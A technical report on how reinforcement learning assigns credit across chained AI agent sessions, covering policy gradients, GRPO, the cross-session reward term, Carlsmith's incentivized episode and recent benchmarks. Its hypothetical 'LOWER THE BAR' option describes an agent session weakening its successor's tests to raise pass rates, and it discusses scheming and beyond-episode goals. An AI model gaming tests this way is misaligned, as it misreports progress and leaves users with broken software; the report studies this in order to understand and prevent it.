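# Credit assignment across chained AI agent sessions, and whether training rewards shaping the successor

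## Chained agent sessions and how reinforcement learning assigns reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learner's actions caused a later result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and numerical reward, and it takes a new form with AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading its instructions, taking an action such as running a command or editing a file, reading the output, and acting again. Long tasks often outlast a single run, so a second run continues from whatever the first one left. The model's developers then have to decide whether to credit the first run's actions for the second run's success. If they do, training strengthens anything in the first run that raised the later score, which could be writing clear notes or weakening a test.

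A *session* is one run of an agent with its own context window, from the first prompt until the agent stops or its context is cleared. The context window is the text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Sessions on the same task, each starting from what the previous one left, form a *chain*. The *handoff* is everything that passes from one session to the next, including notes, summaries, files and the state of the code repository. A *successor* is a later session in the same chain, usually run by the same model weights. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" for the whole log of a task, however many context windows it fills, while *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses "episode" for each stretch between two context resets.

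### Why developers split long tasks

The main reason is the size of the context window. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, mentions a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 131,000 tokens per task. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents in windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens. A larger window helps, but it costs more to run, and models use very long inputs less effectively. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, also warns that performance degrades as the window fills.

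Some reasons for splitting work across sessions apply only to particular models. In a post on harness design (a harness is the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls), an engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. *Compaction*, which replaces a full context with a short summary so that the agent can continue, did not fix this. Clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent from a structured handoff did fix it, but used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated. With Claude Opus 4.5 the problem largely disappeared, and the engineer went back to one continuous run with automatic compaction.

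A session can also end because its machine time runs out. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes running Claude for several days on a physics code. His sample script for a shared cluster reserves 48 hours, and he advises committing work often in case the allocation runs out mid-session. Clearing the context between sessions also reduces rereading, because an agent that keeps its full history must process it again at each step. Zhu and colleagues report that their agent, which clears its context and keeps only a checkpoint, used six to seven times fewer input tokens than one that kept everything. Mishra-Sharma says Anthropic's C compiler project took roughly 2,000 sessions, though many of those ran in parallel rather than in one long chain.

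### What crosses the boundary

With compaction, most of the handoff is a summary. Li and colleagues' agent writes one when its remaining context falls below a threshold, following a fixed instruction to preserve the goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. The new context holds that summary and, by default, the last two turns word for word. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the agent keeps only a plan and a list of verified facts, and it decides for itself when to clear the rest.

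Fully separate sessions hand off work mostly through files. According to AI Engineer's account from its 2026 European conference, Anthropic's November 2025 harness passed on a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository (which keeps the history of every change to the code), a set-up script, and flags that record whether each feature passes its tests. Mishra-Sharma's progress file also records failed approaches so that later sessions don't repeat them. One sample entry records that an equation solver could not handle the system and names its replacement. Claude could also edit the standing instructions, so a session could change the instructions its successor worked under.

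Li and colleagues measured how much the handoff matters by keeping the working agent fixed and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. They used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as the agent and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With about one summary per task, the agent solved 49.0% of tasks using summaries from the weakest of three models, 50.5% using its own, and 55.5% using those from the strongest. The full gap is 13 tasks in a sample of 200, which strongly suggests that summary quality matters but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

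### Resets inside a rollout, and sessions on different days

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a training task, from the prompt to the reward. In most published training on chained contexts, every context boundary falls inside a single rollout. Li and colleagues allow up to three compactions before the attempt ends and a grader scores it. Zhu and colleagues say each of their training trajectories comes from one model solving one question in an uninterrupted run. *ReSum* (2025), a method for web-search agents, cuts a rollout into segments at each summary. Cassano and Rush describe a similar arrangement at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents that model as the company's first with native training across multiple context windows and reports internal runs of more than 24 hours, but does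 not explain how training assigns reward across the windows.

Within a rollout, linking the final score to earlier tokens takes almost no extra work, because the training system already holds the score and every token in one record. When the work is split into sessions on different days, somebody has to build the link between a later result and the earlier session's tokens. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a refund feature that agents build over two days, with a shared store of decisions that each session reads at its start and updates at its end. By the second day, a person may have edited the files, or a newer model may have replaced the old one.

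Research on fully separate takeovers has so far mostly measured how well successors continue the work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupts coding agents and tests whether a separate successor can continue from the repository and the notes. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gives different receiving models the same inherited work, in 300 repository tasks and 739 continuation tasks. In 217 of the repository tasks, the earlier history names at least one relevant file that no longer appears in the recent transcript, so a receiver has to learn of it from the prepared summary or find it again. Neither paper trains the writer of a handoff on its successor's result. For now, claims about how such training affects sessions days apart are therefore extrapolated from results on resets within a rollout.

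### Policy gradients from the beginning

The model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its weights. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The trainer repeatedly samples a response, has a grader give it a reward $R(x,y)$ (perhaps 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail), and adjusts $\theta$ to make well-rewarded responses more likely. The goal is to maximise the average reward, $J(\theta)$.

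There is an obstacle. A test result has no derivative with respect to the weights, so the trainer cannot simply follow the slope of the reward. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, avoids the problem with an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. For a fixed prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

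The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a few samples. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make this response more likely, and the reward sets how far to move them.

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the reward multiplies a separate term for every token the agent wrote. An agent's rollout also contains text it did not write, such as error messages and file contents. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the probabilities of the environment's responses do not depend on the agent's parameters, $\theta$, and therefore drop out of the gradient.

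When rewards can arrive at several points, the trainer replaces $R$ with the *return*, the total reward that the algorithm counts in favour of a given action. For an action at step $t$ the textbook form is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Training on language models usually sets it to 1. With that setting, the update rule that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives for REINFORCE becomes

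$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $s_t$ is everything the agent has in context when it takes it, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Where the sum in $G_t$ stops is a choice of the training set-up. It bears directly on what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the span of consequences to which the training gradients are causally sensitive.

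The remaining symbol, $b$, is the *baseline*. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a failure changes nothing and every success pushes the probability of its response upward, even on a task so easy that success carries hardly any information. Subtracting a typical reward fixes this, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as, for a given prompt, the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored. As Han and Hu (2026) restate in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. A sensible baseline also makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

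The return minus the baseline is the *advantage*. Its sign decides whether the update makes an action more or less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The trainer samples $G$ rollouts from one prompt and computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If the first of four rollouts passes its tests and the other three fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, dividing by four, is about 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs as before. If all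 four rollouts pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

A simple example shows the effect on behaviour. A policy picks among three options by applying the softmax function to three adjustable scores, and each option starts with probability one third. If the successful rollout picked the first option, its advantage of 1.73, with a step size of 0.1, raises the first score by about 0.115 and lowers the other two by about 0.058 each. The probability of the first option rises from 0.333 to 0.373. Training consists of repeating this kind of update over a great many rollouts.

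The group mean breaks the rule about baselines because it includes the reward of the rollout being scored. Han and Hu show that the effect is small. Without the division by the standard deviation, using the group mean gives the same gradient as using the mean of the *other* rollouts, multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. In the example, the successful rollout would score 1 against the others' mean and 0.75 against the group mean, while a failure would score −1/3 and −0.25. Both scores shrink by a factor of 3/4, which a larger step size compensates for. Other methods don't use a group. Li and colleagues sample one rollout per prompt and train a *critic*, a model that predicts the return from the current context, to supply the baseline.

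### The credit assignment problem

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which is crude but workable for short answers. According to Zhang, agents' rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, with one reward at the end, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Useful actions appear more often in successful rollouts, so averaging over enough rollouts should still favor them, but the number needed can be very large. Assigning credit is harder still in a chain, because an early session affects the final result only through its handoff, and a good result may come partly from the notes, the inherited code, the successor's own work, or tests that were easy to pass.

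### An example with three options

A hypothetical example helps compare the alternatives. A user wants a program with two parts. Session 1 builds the first part, and its successor builds the second, starting from the repository and notes that session 1 leaves. An automatic check of each session's part gives that session 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The tests for the successor's part are in the repository, where session 1 can edit them. This is close to ordinary practice. Mishra-Sharma had Claude write its own unit tests as it worked. According to AI Engineer's account, Anthropic's team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it, although the format cannot prevent a destructive edit.

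Session 1 has three options. Under FINISH, it spends all its effort on its own part and leaves little explanation. Under DOCUMENT, it shifts some of that effort to writing notes and tidying the code. Under LOWER THE BAR, it shifts the same amount to weakening the tests its successor must pass.

| Option | Session 1 passes its own check | Successor passes its check | Successor's work meets the user's real need |
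|---|---|---|---|
| FINISH | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DOCUMENT | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LOWER THE BAR | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

FINISH and DOCUMENT leave the tests intact. By assumption, passing the intact tests means meeting the user's need, so the last two columns match for these options. Under LOWER THE BAR, the successor passes nine times in ten, but the user gets working software three times in ten. The grader has access to only the first two columns of figures. The option that training strengthens depends on which of those passes count toward the return for session 1's tokens.

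## When a later session's reward reaches an earlier one

Take a chain of two sessions run by the same policy. Session 1 starts from a context $s_1$, and its agent writes $a_1$, which stands for all of its messages, commands and notes taken together. It earns a reward $R_1$. The successor starts from $s_2$, which includes the handoff, writes $a_2$ and earns $R_2$. If the developers want the chain as a whole to go well, the objective is

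$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R_1 + R_2].$$

The probability of the whole chain is a product. The policy contributes the probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the environment contributes everything else, including how $a_1$ turns into the repository that the successor opens. Only the policy's two factors depend on $\theta$, so the identity behind REINFORCE gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s_2)\right)(R_1 + R_2)\big].$$

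Multiplying out produces four terms, of which the one pairing $a_2$ with $R_1$ vanishes. The grader has fixed $R_1$ before the successor writes anything, so $R_1$ acts as a constant for $a_2$, and a constant times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s_2)$ averages to zero. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)\, R_1] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)\, R_2]}_{\text{cross-session term}} + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s_2)\, R_2].$$

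*Per-session grading* trains each session's tokens only on that session's own reward. This drops only the cross-session term, so training does not follow the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R_1 + R_2]$. It improves the successor's work from whatever handoffs the successor receives, but does not account for the policy having written those handoffs. *Chain reward* keeps the cross-session term because it trains every session's tokens on the result of the whole chain.

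Textbook formulas can leave this choice unstated. *MemSum* (2021), which trains a model to summarise long documents, adds up rewards to the end of the episode, as is usual. In a chain, that could mean the end of session 1 or the end of the last session. The only nonzero reward in *MemSum*'s task comes at the end, as it does in much of the published training on chained contexts. In a chain rewarded this way, $R_1$ is zero, so session 1 learns nothing unless the cross-session term is included.

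*Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of keeping the cross-session term, which it calls *broadcasting*. The trainer computes one GRPO advantage for the whole trajectory and copies it to every token the model wrote, in every session. The paper counts writing a compaction summary as a separate session, so the summary's tokens get the same advantage as the search before it and the answer after it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes an intermediate method, MT-GRPO, which gives early turns their own reward plus a portion of the final outcome. Applied to sessions, this would amount to multiplying the cross-session term by a number between 0 and 1.

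### Why a baseline cannot bring the term back

Under per-session grading, adding a forecast of the successor's reward to the baseline does not change the average update, because a baseline that does not depend on $a_1$ averages out of the gradient, however accurate it is. For example, a critic that forecasts $R_1 + R_2$ at the start of session 1 gives the same value whether the agent goes on to write good notes, bad notes or none.

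For a softmax policy, the average push on an option's score equals the option's probability times the gap between its average reward and the policy's average reward. In the three-option example, if the options are equally likely, the rewards from session 1's own check (0.8, 0.7 and 0.7) push the score of FINISH up by 0.022 and the other two down by 0.011 each, before multiplying by the step size. Adding 0.6, the policy's average for $R_2$, to every option's reward gives 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, which leaves the gaps and therefore the pushes unchanged.

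To recover the cross-session term, the trainer needs a quantity that varies with what session 1 did. The natural one is the successor's average result after a given $a_1$,

$$Q_2(s_1, a_1) = \mathbb{E}[R_2 \mid s_1, a_1].$$

Replacing $R_2$ with $Q_2$ leaves the cross-session term unchanged, because the expectation already averages over everything that happens after $a_1$. In the example, $Q_2$ is 0.3 for FINISH, 0.6 for DOCUMENT and 0.9 for LOWER THE BAR, and the cross-session term pushes their scores by −0.1, 0 and +0.1.

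### Influence, credit and aim

Discussions of this subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

*Influence* means that what session 1 leaves behind changes what the successor does. It is a property of the agents and their environment, and it can exist without training. Li and colleagues' experiment with swapped summary writers measured only influence.

Session 1 gets *credit* when the successor's result enters the return for session 1's tokens. Anyone with access to the training code can check whether this happens.

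*Aim* means that the model writes what it does in order to bring about the successor's result. This is a claim about how the model chooses its actions, and it is by far the hardest of the three to establish.

Each can occur without the others. Under per-session grading, an agent that writes a progress file because its instructions require one has influence but gets no credit. There is credit without influence when a trainer broadcasts the chain's reward but the successor never opens session 1's notes and nothing else about session 1 affects it. $Q_2$ is then the same for every $a_1$, so the cross-session term averages to zero and adds only noise. Chain reward can change how session 1 behaves only if both influence and credit are present.

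Even the two together do not imply that the model aims to help its successor. If listing failed approaches tends to raise the successor's score, chain reward will strengthen the habit of listing them. The model may then do so without considering a successor, much as a person can lock the front door without thinking about burglars. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several families of AI motivation that fit the same selected behaviour equally well. A model might seek influence over deployment, or something close to it, for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might instead have a patchwork of unrelated drives that together produce the same behaviour. A helpful handoff is compatible with all of these motivations.

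An agent can also come to care about later sessions when training gives it no reward from them. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post about agents that care only about the present, separates myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that the first may not produce the second. Its test case is a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. The post argues that even an agent that cares only about its own episode might not press the button, because it expects its predecessor to have reasoned in the same way. If refraining is a sign that the predecessor also refrained, the agent gives up 1 point and avoids a loss of 10. To an observer, the agent would appear to be sparing its successor, although it doesn't care about its successor and no reward passed between episodes. The post presents this as a thought experiment and reports no trained model that behaves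 this way, but the example shows why a cooperative handoff is weak evidence that an agent was rewarded for its successor's results or cares about them.

### Three kinds of successor-shaping

*Successor-shaping* is behaviour in one session that changes how a later session behaves, through the handoff. It comes in three kinds.

**Informing the successor.** Session 1 passes on facts that the successor would otherwise have to rediscover. An example is the entry in Mishra-Sharma's progress file about a solver that could not handle the equations.

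Session 1 changes the work its successor inherits by tidying a module, fixing a bug outside its own task or leaving a migration half done. This affects the successor even if it reads no notes.

Session 1 can change what its successor treats as the goal or as success by editing the tests, marking a feature as passing, rewriting the standing instructions or rewording the user's request.

All three can help or harm. A false note can mislead the successor, while a session that fixes a wrong expected value in a test improves the definition of success. The kinds also overlap. For example, the note "The export function only needs to handle small files" informs the successor if the user said so, but otherwise narrows the goal.

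The cross-session term contains nothing that separates them. Session 1's action enters only through $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)$, the direction that makes the action more likely, and through $Q_2(s_1, a_1)$, a single number. Suppose the successor's work has some quality $W$ and passes when $W$ reaches a bar $B$. Then

$$Q_2(s_1, a_1) = P(W \ge B \mid s_1, a_1).$$

Notes that raise $W$ and edits that lower $B$ can produce the same probability, and if they do, the update favours them equally. In the example, LOWER THE BAR gets the larger push only because 0.9 exceeds 0.6. If 60% of the successors had passed the weakened tests, weakening the tests and writing documentation would have received the same push from this term.

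A better reward can separate DOCUMENT from LOWER THE BAR even though the formula cannot. If the grader judged the successor by the user's real need, $Q_2$ would be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and the pushes would become −0.033, +0.067 and −0.033. Training would then strengthen DOCUMENT and weaken LOWER THE BAR, with no change to the algorithm or how it assigns credit. In practice, this means keeping the tests that decide the reward where session 1 cannot edit them. Session 1 could still misdescribe the goal to its successor, but under a sound grader that would usually lower $R_2$.

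### Carlsmith's two concepts of an episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" to specify how far into the future training pushes a model to look. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward and that the developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no gradient can depend on anything later, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months, and it may be much shorter.

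The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode can differ without anybody noticing. Carlsmith's example is next-token prediction. As he understands the transformer architecture, training also rewards computation at one token that helps predict later ones, so someone who calls each predicted token an episode would be wrong to conclude that training never pushes a language model to think further ahead. For agents, a session is the obvious intuitive episode because it has a clear start and stop. It may also be the incentivized episode if each session is graded separately. If the reward depends on the whole chain, the incentivized episode is the chain, whatever the developers call a session.

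Carlsmith tests the distinction on a dilemma. Each day an agent either takes +1 for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. As he understands it, plain policy gradients teach the agent to take the +1, as Krueger and colleagues found with simple agents. But an agent that inherits +10 does better than expected, so he wonders whether training might reinforce the habit of giving that produced the +10.

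For the average update, the answer follows from the derivation above. Yesterday's gift is already fixed when today's agent chooses, so it is a constant, just as $R_1$ is for $a_2$. The agent chooses between 10 and 11 points if it received the gift, and between 0 and 1 if it did not. Taking the +1 is better by one point in both cases, so training reinforces it equally strongly. This argument does not hold for every algorithm. Carlsmith notes that Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of how much each action is worth, sometimes learns to give.

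It also fails to cover selection outside the gradient. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favours any agent that sacrificed early games for a better final one, even if each gradient update used only one game. A developer who trains with per-session grading and then picks the checkpoint with the best score on a multi-session benchmark would be doing something similar. Carlsmith expects such selection to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. That seems right when the developer is choosing among a handful of checkpoints.

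He defines the incentivized episode through gradients that are causally sensitive to an action's consequences. Under per-session grading, session 1's notes change $R_2$, and $R_2$ changes the update to the shared weights, so the gradients are literally sensitive to what session 1 did. But they do not make $a_1$ more or less likely because of its effect on $R_2$. Causal sensitivity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for direct pressure, which fits his remark that the incentivized episode can be shorter than the training run. The stricter test is whether the gradient includes the cross-session term, in which the later result multiplies the gradient of the earlier action's log probability.

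### Rewards based on predictions

Carlsmith deliberately leaves predicted consequences out of his definition. Suppose a model acts at time 1, a person predicts at time 2 how many gold coins the action will have earned by time 5, and the trainer applies a gradient at time 3 based on the prediction. If the prediction is perfect, the gradient is the same as if the trainer had waited to count the coins. Carlsmith still counts only consequences that have happened and then affected the gradient, but he warns that predictions are one way to train long-horizon behaviour with short episodes.

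For chained sessions, this exclusion covers many cases. A grader who scores the handoff at the end of session 1 by how well a successor would do with it is making such a prediction. If the score equals $Q_2(s_1, a_1)$, the average update to session 1 is exactly the cross-session term, even though no successor has run yet. On Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode ends at the session boundary, but training strengthens the same handoffs as chain reward would. Xu and colleagues already use a measured forecast of roughly this sort, comparing how probable the correct answer is under the model's context before and after each session. Knowing that the incentivized episode is one session therefore does not settle whether training rewards successor-shaping, which also depends on whether any reward inside the session stands in for the successor's result. Errors in the forecast enter the update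 too, so training can favour notes that only look useful.

### An objection to the definition

A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. The episode is supposed to be a unit of time for which we know "by definition" that training does not directly push the model to care about consequences after it ends. The commenter argues that we can settle by definition which events do the incentivizing, but not what they incentivize, and proposes the term "incentivizing episode" instead.

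In the deliberately extreme supporting example, developers with superb tools for reading a model's internals reward it for showing the internal patterns of caring about what happens after the episode. All the reward arrives within the episode, but it directly trains the model to care about what happens afterwards. Less contrived versions need only a correlation. If models that do well within the episode are more likely to have some longer-range goal, rewarding good performance also favours that goal, just as keeping $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small.

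By August 2026 nobody had replied to the forum comment, but *Scheming AIs* had already anticipated part of it. Carlsmith discusses a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. He grants that if actually pursuing long-term profit earns the most reward, it is natural to say that training "directly pressures" the model toward that goal. He still calls the goal beyond-episode because the gradients never depend on the later profits themselves, and he concedes that a precise definition would be tricky.

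The commenter is right about goals. Later in the same report, Carlsmith says his main reason for not expecting goals that reach past the episode is that, by definition, the gradients do not directly pressure the model to have them. That argument moves from which results enter the return to which motives the resulting updates favour, and his own profit example shows that these are separate questions. But the commenter goes too far in saying that the only consequences we can rule out are those after the end of training. For a given algorithm we can often rule out more. Under per-session grading with plain policy gradients, the average update to session 1 contains no term in $R_2$, which follows from the algebra rather than from a definition. The commenter also allows that the practical implications may be slight if the point only turns "this can't happen" into "this is rare". The concept still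 holds as an account of credit, which is how it is useful for chained sessions.

### Three hard cases

If session 1 ends on Monday and its successor's tests run on Thursday, the delay itself doesn't change the cross-session term. Monday's tokens can still receive credit if the trainer kept them and applies Thursday's result to them. The trainer could update on $R_1$ immediately and on $R_2$ later, although the weights will have changed in between. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and the objective that Xu and colleagues use contains this ratio. If training finishes on Wednesday, Monday's notes still influence Thursday's result but never receive credit for it.

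Carlsmith ties the incentivized episode to calendar time, which fits chained sessions badly because a weekend between two sessions would lengthen the episode by two days without changing any update. He notes that a model may track time in steps or tokens, and that a training run can pause and restart. Counting sessions is a better measure of how far credit reaches in a chain. His warning about going back to edit rewards still applies. If Monday's reward can be revised until Thursday, a model that cares about its recorded reward has a reason to care about everything that could change the record before then.

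Long delays also make credit assignment hard in practice. Zhang lists assigning credit for storing information and updating summaries as an open problem, because the delay between storing information and using it is far longer than current methods look ahead. He suggests building on eligibility traces, a classical technique that keeps a fading record of past actions so a late reward can still reach them.

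**A chain whose sessions use different models.** Let session 1 run on a model with weights $\theta$ and the successor on another with weights $\phi$. The gradient for the first model is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)(R_1 + R_2)].$$

The term for $a_2$ drops out because the successor's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, but the cross-session term remains. For the first model, the successor is part of the environment, like a compiler. Chain reward can therefore train one model to shape another, and it reinforces whatever works on the particular successor used in training. In the discussion under *Open Problems with Myopia*, one reader objected that an agent in a later episode hardly seems to be the same agent, but credit assignment does not depend on whether it is. If the sessions share weights, the same updates teach the policy both to write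 handoffs and to read them, and the two skills can adapt to each other.

Suppose session 1 fixes a payment bug, and a week later another session adds a search page to the same repository. The sessions work on different tasks, so they do not form a chain, but session 1 still influences the later session through the code, tests and any standing instructions it changed. If the trainer scores the search page and applies the result only to the tokens of the session that built it, session 1 gets no credit. If the trainer instead adds up rewards over all work in the repository, the cross-session term appears, and the incentivized episode extends to work that nobody had planned when session 1 ran.

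Developers are most likely to miss this when the training environment does not reset. Carlsmith observes that people often choose their intuitive episodes because the environment resets between them, so one episode cannot influence the next and the question of credit does not arise. In a persistent repository, earlier sessions can affect later ones, which can also break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. Suppose the trainer runs the four attempts of a GRPO group one after another in a repository that keeps its changes. If the first attempt leaves notes that turn the second from a failure (reward 0) into a success (reward 1), the group's mean reward rises by 0.25, and the first attempt's reward minus the mean falls by the same amount. Training would discourage leaving useful notes and encourage leaving the repository in a worse state for the next attempt.

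## Grading each session on its own result

In the three-option example, per-session grading first pushes the score of FINISH up by 0.022 and the scores of DOCUMENT and LOWER THE BAR down by 0.011 each. These pushes are small, but all later ones are in the same direction. With a step size of 0.1, FINISH reaches 90% probability after about 1,080 average updates.

By then session 1 passes its own check 79% of the time, up from 73%, but its successor passes only 34.5% of the time, down from 60%. The successor's work meets the user's real need 31.5% of the time, down from 40%. The algorithm is working as designed, since its update never included the cross-session term.

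LOWER THE BAR shrinks exactly as fast as DOCUMENT, which is the safety argument for this scheme and the reason a training method called MONA deliberately cuts credit between steps. But the protection depends on how much effort the bad option takes. The example assumes that weakening the tests takes as much effort as writing documentation. If it instead takes one quick edit, so that session 1 still passes its own check 80% of the time, the updates become +0.011 for FINISH, −0.022 for DOCUMENT and +0.011 for LOWER THE BAR. Training still gives session 1 no credit for its successor's easy pass, but it no longer discourages the edit. Per-session grading discourages effort spent on the successor, whether honest or not, so it wouldn't discourage notes that took no effort either.

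### How much later work depends on earlier code

The size of the loss depends on how much one session's work affects the next, and several benchmarks from 2026 measure that effect for code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces the largest, BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the commit histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the repository left by the previous request. After every submission, hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything the earlier requests should have established. The agent never learns the result, or that it is working on a chain, and the next request follows whether or not the last one succeeded.

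Ten agents completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. A chain counts as complete if the final repository passes all of its hidden tests, and on average the agents completed 51% of chains. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7%. On average, only 39% of attempts completed all 20 requests without breaking a test that had passed.

Cuadron and Gupta then separated the effect of building on an agent's code from the effect of its undetected mistakes. They gave agents the same request on code written by human developers and on code that the agent had written and hidden tests had verified. Success rates differed by no more than four percentage points for any model. Undetected mistakes had a much larger effect. Requests on a broken repository failed about twice as often as those on a clean one, and 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same requests on the developers' code.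 Agents repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests in later requests.

These results are fairly encouraging for per-session grading. Most of the measured damage came from mistakes that a thorough test at the end of the session would have caught, and training could penalise those mistakes without credit from later sessions. The grader would need to be better than the agent's own tests, which barely lowered the chance of a miss. It would also need to rerun the earlier tests, because in 23% to 43% of attempts a later request broke something that had worked.

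The four-point gap is a poor guide to the value of notes, though, because agents in BOBA-Bench did not know that anyone would continue their work and so had no reason to write any. Code that passes its tests can also have structural problems that build up slowly. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) targets these by having an agent keep working in its own workspace as the specifications change, so that later code builds on earlier poor architectural choices, and measuring code quality at each step. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a shorter design, in which an agent rewrites functions removed from a project and a follow-on issue is then attempted on both the agent's version and the original. None of these benchmarks trains an agent, so they show that one session influences another but not how training would change that influence.

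### Reasoning Cache and the summaries it does not reward

One published method grades each session separately and works well. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems over many short turns. In each turn, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, and discards the reasoning. The next turn starts from the problem and the summary. Each turn is a session in this report's terms, and the summary is the handoff.

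During training, the model runs three turns on a problem. The trainer picks two of the summaries, samples eight new attempts from each, and rewards each attempt based on its own final answer. It does not train the model on the summary tokens. An attempt also gets no credit for making a later one easier, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge by calling their rewards myopic.

The trained model scored 66.3% on HMMT November 2025, a mathematics competition, with a budget of 192,000 tokens. The untrained model scored 56.7% with the same method and budget, and 39.8% in a single 16,000-token run. With 512,000 tokens, the trained model reached nearly 70%. Training each turn on its own answer therefore improved results when the process ran for many more turns than it had in training.

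This probably works because every turn attempts the same problem. An attempt that gets closer to the right answer tends to leave a better summary too, so the turn's reward is a good proxy for the chain's reward. Software sessions often lack this property. In the three-option example, session 1 can finish its part and leave nothing useful for the second part. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which gives the model no incentive to explore an alternative approach, or collect auxiliary information, that would hurt its current answer but help several turns later.

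In preliminary experiments, they also rewarded the summaries. Each summary's reward was the fraction of the next turn's attempts that reached the correct answer, which is a sampled estimate of $Q_2$, the successor's average result after a given handoff. In theory this is the right quantity to reward, but rewarding it made training worse. A model trained only to write summaries was no better than the untrained model. Training on both summaries and reasoning beat the untrained model but did worse than training on reasoning alone.

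Wu and colleagues blame credit assignment. On a hard problem, a faithful summary earns zero reward because the next attempt fails anyway. Comparing several summaries of the same reasoning would control for the problem's difficulty, but it would still give no training signal when every attempt fails. The result comes from one small model and one set of training settings, and summarising was already the easier half of the model's job. It is a reason to expect trouble with rewarding handoffs, but only weak evidence that the idea can't work.

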